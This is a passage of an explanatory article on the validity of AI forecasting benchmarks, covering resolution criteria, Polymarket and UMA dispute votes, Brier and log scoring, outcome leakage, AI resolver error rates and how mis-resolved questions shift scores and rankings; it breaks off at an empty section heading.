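# Ambiguous resolutions, leaked outcomes and the validity of AI forecasting benchmarks

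## How does a forecasting benchmark turn an event into a score?

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about events and a procedure for grading the answers. Forecasters give each event a probability, the organizers find out what happened, and a formula computes a score from the probability and the outcome. Meteorologists developed much of the method for checking weather forecasts. In recent years researchers have applied it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasting is an attractive test because good forecasts help people make decisions and because a model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. The second advantage is easy to lose in practice, as following a single question from start to finish helps to show.

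### The life of a question

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast for points and prizes, once ran the question "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" That wording alone doesn't settle the answer, because the US government publishes several unemployment rates and later revises them, the November figure comes out in December, and a published 5.0% may be 5.04% before rounding. The question's author therefore has to attach resolution criteria, a written rule that specifies sources and dates and determines which answer counts as correct.

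Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source, specify how to handle edge cases and supply a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They should also check that a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the criteria had been met, a test the platform credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The question "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. "Will the US lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings?" comes much closer to passing, but the writer should still specify whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or adjusted for local prices, because the two rankings can have different leaders.

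The question then opens, and forecasters enter probabilities, which they may revise until it closes. When the answer will be published at a known time, as with a scheduled statistical release, Metaculus advises closing the question just beforehand so that nobody can forecast after seeing the answer. Metaculus also strongly discourages editing a question after it opens, because existing forecasts would then apply to a different question. AI benchmarks often reduce this process to one exchange. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, the model receives the question, the criteria and a forecast date that it must treat as today, and it returns a probability.

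Later a resolver records the resolution, the outcome that serves as the correct answer. On Metaculus only administrators can do this. Elsewhere the resolver may be a group of users who vote, a script that reads a database, or another AI system. The unemployment question resolved No because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline.

Metaculus does not score a question if it resolves it as Ambiguous, meaning that nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, meaning that the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Annulment is also the general term for dropping a question from scoring. One question was whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The feature already existed when the question opened, which the author had not known. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, although Annulled seems to fit better under the definitions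 it adopted in April 2023. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the contract carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. In this sense, a question is ambiguous if informed people applying its criteria in good faith could resolve it differently. Metaculus also sometimes reverses a resolution after discovering an error.

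### From a probability to a number

The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gave the unemployment question a 70% chance of Yes scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

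The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. If the question resolves No, a forecaster who said 70% gave No a 30% chance and scores ln 0.3 = −1.20, while one who said 30% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36.

| Forecast of Yes | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Log, if Yes | Log, if No |
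|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this asymmetry to warn against false certainty. The same change worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02 if the event does not happen. A single confident miss can therefore dominate an average log score, but it adds at most 1 to a Brier total.

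Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define this formally in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, for scores where higher is better. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back to at least 1952.

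For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term is uncertainty about the event itself, which no report can remove. The first term is zero only when *f* = *p*. If *p* is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 expected from an exaggerated report of 90%. The honest report also does better under the log score, with an expected −0.61 compared with −0.76.

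A scoring formula is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, and forecasters are asked whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, 17%, earns 0.72 on average, but 5% earns 0.80 and 0% earns more still. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposed a more readable "Brier Index", one minus the square root of the average Brier score, and described it as strictly proper. A reader objected that on a single question the index is just one minus the absolute error, which is the same score as in the die example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the proposal, conceded the error and said that it does not affect the ranking on its leaderboard.

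### Why one question settles almost nothing

About three in ten 70% forecasts should end in No, so a No doesn't by itself make the forecast bad. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% is slightly better than one who says 60%. When the event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.16 respectively, where lower is better. When it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.36, so the worse forecaster wins. Over many such questions, the better forecaster leads by an average of 0.01 per question, but the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

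Score gaps in real contests can also be too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus' scale. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten.

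It also matters whether the questions are independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a system that makes forecasts in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election, so a hundred such questions provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

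Averages are also hard to compare across question sets that differ in difficulty. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. A score of 0.10 may look impressive only because the organizers chose many unlikely events. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

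### When a question is asked, and where it comes from

A live question is one that the system forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only such questions. The outcome may not be known for months or years, so a developer who wants to compare two versions of a system this week cannot use live questions.

A retrospective question has an outcome that is already known when the test is run. Researchers usually use these questions in a backtest, where the system should forecast using only information from before an earlier "as-of date". They pick questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data, so that the model won't have learned the outcomes in training. A backtest gives a score immediately, but the score is valid only to the extent that the system doesn't know what happened after the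 as-of date.

A market-sourced question comes from a prediction market such as Polymarket, where people bet real money on outcomes, or from a forecasting platform such as Metaculus. It usually comes with a crowd price, which is the probability implied by the bets or by the users' combined forecasts. A market-sourced question can be either live or retrospective, since those terms refer only to when the system is asked the question.

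| | Asked live | Asked retrospectively |
|---|---|---|
| **Market-sourced** | A Polymarket question that is still open | The same question a year later, with an as-of date in its first week |
| **From elsewhere** | Whether a conflict database will show at least 10% more protests in Niger next month | A question about 2024 that a researcher writes in 2025 from old news reports |

Benchmarks are also commonly divided into static ones and dynamic ones, which regularly receive new questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, uses this division. It overlaps with the division into live and retrospective benchmarks, but the two are not the same. For example, a fixed set of questions about next year is static, but it is live for models that answer it now and retrospective for models tested after the answers are known.

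### Three ways a good score can mislead

In a hypothetical backtest with an as-of date in January 2021, a model gives the unemployment question a 4% chance of Yes. The recorded answer is No, so the Brier score is 0.0016, close to perfect. There are three separate reasons to doubt that this score shows the model can forecast, and discussions of benchmarks often conflate them.

The recorded answer may be wrong or disputable. If the resolver had read the wrong data series and entered Yes, the same 4% forecast would have scored 0.92. Label noise means both the share of recorded resolutions that are wrong and the error this adds to scores. Nothing about the forecaster causes it, and a human who had forecast 4% would have received the same score.

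Another worry is that the system had access to the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating the probability of Yes given an information set, which contains only what was available before the moment of forecasting. A forecast that draws on anything outside the set is inadmissible. Leakage is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the system anyway. It can come through a search result that contains a later update (retrieval leakage), training data that already covered the event (memory leakage), or the way researchers selected or worded the questions, if that lets the system deduce the answer (logical leakage). *Forecast-Dojo* includes an instruction never to forecast from memory of how the event turned out, but an evaluator has to test whether a model can obey it.

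A score can measure something other than forecasting ability even when the answer is right and nothing has leaked. In January 2021 the model could have looked up the crowd's probability on Metaculus and repeated it. That probability was public on the as-of date, so using it was allowed. The resulting forecast may be excellent, but it provides very little evidence about the model's own judgment. Paleka and colleagues raise a related problem with leaderboards. A system that treats one election result as certain, and adjusts all its other forecasts to match, will do badly on average but has a decent chance of finishing first.

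These distinctions matter more because the leading forecasters have similar scores. In early 2026, the best AI systems on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.086 for superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Minor faults can create or erase a gap of about 0.02. A forecaster who was right and nearly certain scores almost 1 on a question whose answer is recorded wrongly, so two such errors in a hundred questions add about 0.02 to the average. If a rival was just as certain, the errors affect both scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. But answers leaked into one system's search results don't help the human forecasters. If that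 system learns the answers to seven questions in a hundred that it would otherwise have forecast at 50%, its average falls by 0.0175, slightly more than the early 2026 gap.

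## How often are forecasting questions ambiguous or wrongly resolved?

Even a few wrong resolutions can obscure the difference between leading forecasters, but nobody seems to have a good general figure for how common such errors are. The most direct estimate comes from one set of machine-written questions, where a human checker disagreed with 4 of 100 recorded resolutions. Prediction markets supply far more data, but mostly on disputes, and people can dispute a correct resolution or overlook a wrong one.

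### How a question becomes ambiguous

The simplest fault is a word that the rules leave undefined. In June 2026, a Polymarket question about an Iran peace deal, with $345 million at issue, got stuck after the parties reached an interim agreement. The rules required a "permanent" deal, and traders disagreed about what that meant (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

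Questions with deadlines can be ambiguous because an event often has more than one date. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin in May. Strategy sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterward. The market resolved No, and some traders sued Polymarket.

A source can also change or stop publishing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. A resolver who visits in January sees only the current page, which may not show when a grant appeared. Another question in the paper failed because a government shutdown stopped the data collection it relied on. Other questions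 depend on one company's judgment. A Polymarket question on whether Bitcoin's unknown creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, has moved any coins relies on the wallets that the data firm Arkham labels as Satoshi's. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that by December 6, 2026, traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the question as "Yes".

Reliable sources may give different answers to the same question. Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, settles its question on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* that the two stations often differ, so a question that named neither could have two official answers.

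A question's author may not anticipate the actual outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) notes that Polymarket's market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship allowed only one winner. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title.

Many badly written questions still resolve without complaint because the outcome never depends on the unclear wording. If the Iran talks had collapsed, nobody would have needed to know what "permanent" meant. Ambiguity is therefore hard to count from outcomes alone.

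### How Polymarket decides an outcome

A platform that holds people's money has to settle a question even when the wording is poor. Kalshi's own staff do this, with a committee for unclear cases. Polymarket uses an automatic price feed for its short-term "up or down" price markets and relies on UMA for the rest. UMA is a system in which outsiders propose answers and the holders of a digital token vote on contested ones. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records. With details from Polymarket's help pages and Liu and colleagues, it goes roughly like this:

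1. When a question opens, a program on the blockchain stores the rules and sends UMA a request for the answer. The rules decide the outcome, Polymarket tells traders, even if the title suggests something else. The question's creator can publish clarifications later.
2. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
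3. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond, according to *How are prediction markets resolved* and Liu and colleagues. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final.
4. A first dispute usually resets the question, and someone has to make a new proposal.
5. A dispute over the new proposal can send the question to a vote, in which people with more UMA tokens have more say. An answer needs 65% to win. Voters can choose Yes, No, "unknown", which pays both sides half, or "too early", which sends the question back for another proposal later.

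UMA penalizes incorrect voters, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. The winning answer counts as correct, with no higher authority to check it, so a voter does best by guessing how everyone else will vote. This leads people to the truth when the facts are obvious, but it can produce a large majority for an answer that many informed people would reject if the wording is unclear.

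### The Zelenskyy suit

The question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" covered May 22 to June 30, 2025. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn military-style clothing in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Traders had already disputed one of his outfits in May, and that market resolved No, as Digital Money Box's *Zelenskyy Suit Controversy Ends in “No” on Polymarket, Traders Cry Foul* reports.

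On June 24 he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, an outfit the menswear writer Derek Guy called "both a suit and not a suit." Traders who had bet on Yes pointed out that many news outlets had called it a suit, and DL News reported that they also argued it met most definitions of one. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces did not form a matching set.

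UMA's token holders voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | Winning answer | Share of vote | Share for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| June 30 | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| July 4 | No | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market resolved No on July 8, after $242 million in trading. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* reported that UMA first ruled the outfit a suit and then reversed itself. Yes never won a vote, so the first "ruling" was probably a proposal that someone then disputed.

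In the last vote, only 0.02% of the voting power went to "unknown", the one answer that would have acknowledged the ambiguity. The lopsided result is weak evidence that the question was clear, because voters had reason to follow the expected majority and a few people held much of the power. The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of average turnout, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, puts the top five wallets at 45.6% of votes and the top 13 above 65%, enough to pass a decision. These figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because they use different dates or denominators. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote, and The Defiant said there was no proof of manipulation.

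A vote can also go wrong when the question is fairly clear. In March 2025 a market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed resolving the market as Yes, and the proposal survived a challenge after a large token holder voted for it. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. A benchmark that imported both markets would record one disputable answer and one wrong answer, with nothing in the data to distinguish them from ordinary resolutions.

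### How often people dispute an outcome

Disputes are rare. Wen and colleagues found disputes in 558 (0.40%) of the 140,582 Polymarket records they downloaded in October 2025. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports disputes in 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 markets with a usable history, in data through May 2026. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals through November 2025, a rate of about 1%.

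These counts are hard to reconcile. Of the disputes Nechepurenko counted, 253 concerned questions that had already been reset. That leaves about 1,350 first-round disputes, more than twice as many as Wen and colleagues found a month earlier, so the status field they searched may omit many. Liu and colleagues worked with 3,029 Polymarket markets that had gone to a vote before June 2026, almost double the number that Mahrous and Di Pietro found had been disputed at all. Mahrous and Di Pietro had no dispute history for a third of their markets, mostly older ones, which may explain part of the difference. I trust these figures only enough to say that roughly 0.3% to 1% of Polymarket questions are disputed.

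Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in "Yes", 19% in "No" and 2% in "unknown". A "too early" verdict means that someone proposed an answer before the rules allowed it, which can happen even when the question is clear.

Clarifications are another sign of unclear wording. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from question creators, on 1,350 of 185,550 questions (0.7%). Most came before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications matter for AI benchmarks because a model may forecast under the original rules but be graded under the clarified ones.

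### Does the wording matter?

Wen and colleagues also asked four AI models to predict, from a market's rules alone, whether it would be disputed. The test contained 549 disputed markets and 549 others chosen at random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57%. Wen and colleagues concluded that the quality of the wording is not decisive and that disputes arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports.

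Their own results suggest that the text did contain a signal. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 40% on 1,098 markets, a score that chance would almost never produce. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 26% of the disputed markets and 46% of the undisputed ones, the opposite of the correct pattern. Reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, higher than Claude's.

Mahrous and Di Pietro provide stronger evidence by comparing each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). In a separate analysis, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those that used a mechanical data feed.

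Market rules with at least one clause about edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro suspect that rule writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such a clause, those whose rules covered edge cases more fully had fewer disputes. This might explain GPT-4o's result, if the model treated an edge-case clause as a sign of careful drafting.

All this evidence is correlational, and some subjects are hard to write clear rules about. Nobody can pick out individual disputes from the text, either. Mahrous and Di Pietro's model rated a disputed market riskier than an undisputed one 78% of the time, but even among the 5% of markets it rated riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in dispute. Wording may still matter a lot, even though Wen and colleagues were right that rules are a poor guide to which markets will be disputed.

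### A direct check on machine-written questions

Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to generate a large set of questions and other agents to resolve them, and a person checked a sample. They work for FutureSearch, which sells the agents used in this study and other AI forecasting and research tools, so they have an interest in a good result.

Agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Other agents rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could resolve it. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499. The questions were due to resolve by the end of 2025.

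In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcome of each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The AI system had made four errors in this sample. It had annulled only one of the three questions the forecaster would have annulled, and it had wrongly resolved one other question as yes and another as no.

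Bosse and colleagues estimate from these counts that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver was wrong on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). The estimates are higher than 3% and 4% because the uniform prior in effect adds one faulty and one sound question to the sample, so the first estimate is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9%.

The intervals are wide, and the study measures only how often the AI system disagreed with one careful human, whose judgment it treats as the truth. A second independent checker would have been very useful for estimating how often two careful humans would disagree.

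Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% at Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. I find this comparison weak. Their interval reaches 8.4%, so the two rates could be equal. Their questions also ran for about three months at most, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or for something unforeseen to happen. The rate also depends on how readily a platform annuls questions, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean clearer questions. Only 0.4% of the resolved Polymarket markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's data ended in a 50–50 split, a void or some other unusual settlement, and differences in policy may explain part of the gap with Metaculus.

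Outside experts also rated 149 of the generated questions. They rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting. The paper reports that they accepted 122 (75.2%), but this must be a misprint for 112, which fits both the percentage and the total. The 8.1% is higher than the estimated annulment rate, which would make sense if some flawed questions resolve without trouble, but the samples are so small that the difference could be chance.

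### How well do AI systems resolve questions?

A 4.9% error rate is encouraging, but it applies to questions that an AI had already judged easy for an AI to resolve. The errors also lean toward resolving questions that should have been annulled. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that these agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

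The agents also had trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of it, but a reliable answer required searching the sanctions database.

Kota tested AI resolvers on a less selected set of 1,189 Kalshi questions. Three models received the same search results, up to ten per question, and answered Yes or No. Individually, they matched Kalshi's resolution 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence reached 83.4%. Always answering No would have scored 59%. Kota calls one of the models GPT-5 nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results, so it is unclear which was used.

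Voting helped so little because the models made the same mistakes. Three independent resolvers with 82% accuracy would reach about 91% by majority vote:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The models often lacked the evidence they needed to resolve a question. One unambiguous question asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would exceed 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered No. More capable models might notice that the evidence was inadequate, but they would also need a better search to answer correctly.

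When all three models agreed and had high average confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.8% when they disagreed. A benchmark could therefore accept the answers on which the models confidently agree and send the remaining questions to people.

In another version, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy fell by seven percentage points, to 76%. Kota blames confident models for persuading others of wrong answers, but this can't explain the drop, because the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two. Even where the models agreed before any discussion, they were right only 80% of the time, against 88% in the version without debate, so something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompts.

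Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 markets, all of which had been disputed and had since resolved. They asked each model about each market three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the final outcome 88% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time, and a version of it built for web search agreed 71% of the time.

A resolver needs to know what happened, so the models were right to look for news of the event, but they could also have found UMA's verdict. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before the decision, but report no filter on later pages and no check on what the models read. The verdicts were already public, so some of the models' agreement with UMA may come from copying. Even a model that followed the instruction could have found the market price, which may have shown how traders expected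 the vote to go. On a question like the Zelenskyy suit, agreement with UMA shows only that the model sided with the voters.

### Why these rates can't be pooled

It is tempting to combine all these numbers into one error rate for forecasting questions. They measure different things:

| Measure | Reported rate | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | 3.9% (Bosse and colleagues), about 8% (Metaculus) | Questions that a resolver declines to settle, or should | Ambiguous questions that the resolver settles anyway |
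| Dispute | About 0.3% to 1% (Polymarket) | Outcomes that someone paid to challenge | Wrong outcomes that nobody challenged |
| Resolver error | 4.9% (Bosse and colleagues), 17% (Kota's best system) | Answers that differ from a reference answer | Mistakes in the reference answer |
| Expert rejection | 8.1% (Bosse and colleagues) | Questions that look flawed to a reader | Flaws that only events reveal |

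The suit question was disputed three times but never annulled, and by UMA's standard it was resolved without error. The S&P 500 question was unambiguous but had a resolver error. The categories also overlap. Two of the four resolver errors in Bosse and colleagues' sample were missed annulments, so adding 3.9% and 4.9% would count them twice.

None of these studies measured how often *undisputed* Polymarket resolutions are wrong. For a benchmark that takes its questions from Polymarket, this would be the most useful number, because about 99% of resolutions are undisputed. Measuring it would require at least two people to independently resolve each market in a random sample of settled markets. At 13 minutes per question, two people could check 500 markets in a little over 200 combined hours.

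## How far can wrong resolutions move scores and rankings?

A human checker found four mistakes in Bosse and colleagues' sample of 100 resolutions, and two of them were plain reversals, one in each direction. A 2% reversal rate can matter because leading forecasters are often only 0.01 or 0.02 apart in Brier score. The harm depends mainly on whether the errors are random. Random errors raise everyone's score and make real differences harder to detect, while errors that repeatedly favor one forecaster can change who wins.

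### Random errors and the Brier score

Suppose the resolver reverses each outcome with probability *h*, whatever the question and whatever happened. A forecast *p* then has an expected measured score of

(1 − 2*h*) × clean score + *h*(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

where the clean score is what the forecast would earn with correct resolutions. To derive this, note that the forecast keeps its clean score with probability 1 − *h* and otherwise gets the score for the opposite outcome. The scores for the two outcomes are *p*² and (1 − *p*)², so the opposite score is their sum minus the clean score.

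The first term shrinks the gaps between forecasters' scores, by 10% if *h* is 5%. The second term adds a penalty that depends only on how confident the forecast is. At the same *h*, the penalty is 0.025 for a forecast of 50% and 0.05 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Together they can make an honest forecast lose. Take an event with a true probability of 2%:

| Forecast | Expected Brier, correct resolutions | Expected Brier, 5% reversed |
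|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0657 |
| 7% | 0.0221 | 0.0634 |

If an event has a 2% chance of happening and the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes, it records Yes 6.8% of the time (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), so a forecast of 6.8% has the best expected score. The Brier score is still proper for the recorded outcome, but not for the event. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, makes this point about weather forecasts and adds that changes in the quality of the observations can hide real changes in performance.

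The formula is simpler for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The expected measured score is then *h* + (1 − 4*h*) × clean score. Random errors shrink every calibrated forecaster's expected score by the same factor and add the same constant, so they cannot change the forecasters' expected order as long as *h* is below 25%. The 7% forecaster in the table overtakes the honest one only because its miscalibration happens to match the errors.

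Wrong resolutions change scores much more than they change rankings. A calibrated forecaster who would score 0.10 with every question resolved correctly would score 0.130 if 5% of questions were resolved the wrong way, and 0.112 if 2% were. Switching to a better resolver could therefore improve a benchmark's scores by 0.018 with no change in forecasting, which is slightly more than the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026.

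Random errors also make real differences harder to detect. Telling an honest 70% forecaster from a 60% one takes about 340 questions without errors, about 480 if 2% of resolutions are reversed, and about 970 if 5% are. At 5%, the errors shrink the better forecaster's expected lead from 0.010 to 0.006 per question.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score's penalty for a confident forecast has no upper limit, so wrong resolutions distort it more. Paleka and colleagues use a toy model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the forecaster knows each one exactly. The resolver reverses outcomes at a constant rate *h*, equally often in both directions and independently of the question.

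In this model, honest forecasts have an expected log score of −(0.5 + *h*). The forecaster does better by refusing to go below some probability *t* or above 1 − *t*, and the best limit is

*t* = 2*h* / (1 + 2*h*).

If *h* is 5%, the forecaster should report 9.1% when the true probability is below 9.1%, and 90.9% when it is above 90.9%. This improves the expected score from −0.550 to −0.545. The gain is roughly 2*h*², so with 2% reversals it is below 0.001. Reporting the probability of the *recorded* outcome, as in the Brier example, would score better still, at −0.543 when *h* is 5%.

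The toy model spreads probabilities evenly, so it has few near-certain questions, where reversals worsen scores most. Real benchmarks can have many more. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, found that about half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If reversals were as common on those questions as on others, hedging would improve scores more than it does in the toy model.

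Reversing one resolution changes the log-score gap between two forecasters by the difference in their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the forecast probability. If one forecast 0.1% and the other 2%, the gap changes by 3.0, or 0.006 when averaged over 500 questions. The average Brier-score gap would change by less than 0.0001.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reduces this sensitivity by keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% during training, so no valid forecast can score below about −6.9. A model rewarded on faulty resolutions during training also has the same incentive to hedge. This follows from the algebra, but the paper's experiments did not test it, because they varied the scoring rule and not the error rate.

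### Correcting for a known error rate

If the evaluator knows how often the resolver errs, it is possible to recover the clean score on average. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula that works for any proper score and allows different error rates for Yes and No. When the two rates are equal, it becomes

corrected score = [(1 − *h*) × score for the recorded outcome − *h* × score for the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2*h*).

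For the 2% forecast with *h* = 5%, the corrected Brier score is −0.053 if the recorded outcome is No and 1.014 if it is Yes. Both fall outside the 0-to-1 range of an ordinary Brier score, but their expected value is 0.0196, the same as the clean score. The correction also adds noise, because the two possible scores for a given forecast are 11% further apart than without it.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of *h* is accurate. If the evaluator assumes *h* is 5% when it is actually 2%, the same forecast gets an expected corrected score of −0.011, which is better than a perfect forecaster could get if every resolution were correct. Bosse and colleagues' estimate of their resolver's error rate has a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%, which is far too wide to correct scores reliably.

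Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. Their method compares how often one, two and three reports on the same question are Yes, and requires knowing only whether Yes or No is the more common true outcome. But it assumes that the reports err independently, and AI resolvers do not. In Bosse and colleagues' study, two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently prompted copy on 100 to 102. The method would count shared mistakes as agreement and so underestimate the error rate.

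*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) deals with uncertainty about which record is right by using two observational datasets that sometimes disagree. It scores forecasts against each one in turn while treating the other as the truth, with corrections that Ferro developed. Researchers could do the same for a forecasting benchmark if they had two independent sets of resolutions.

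### What contested questions can do

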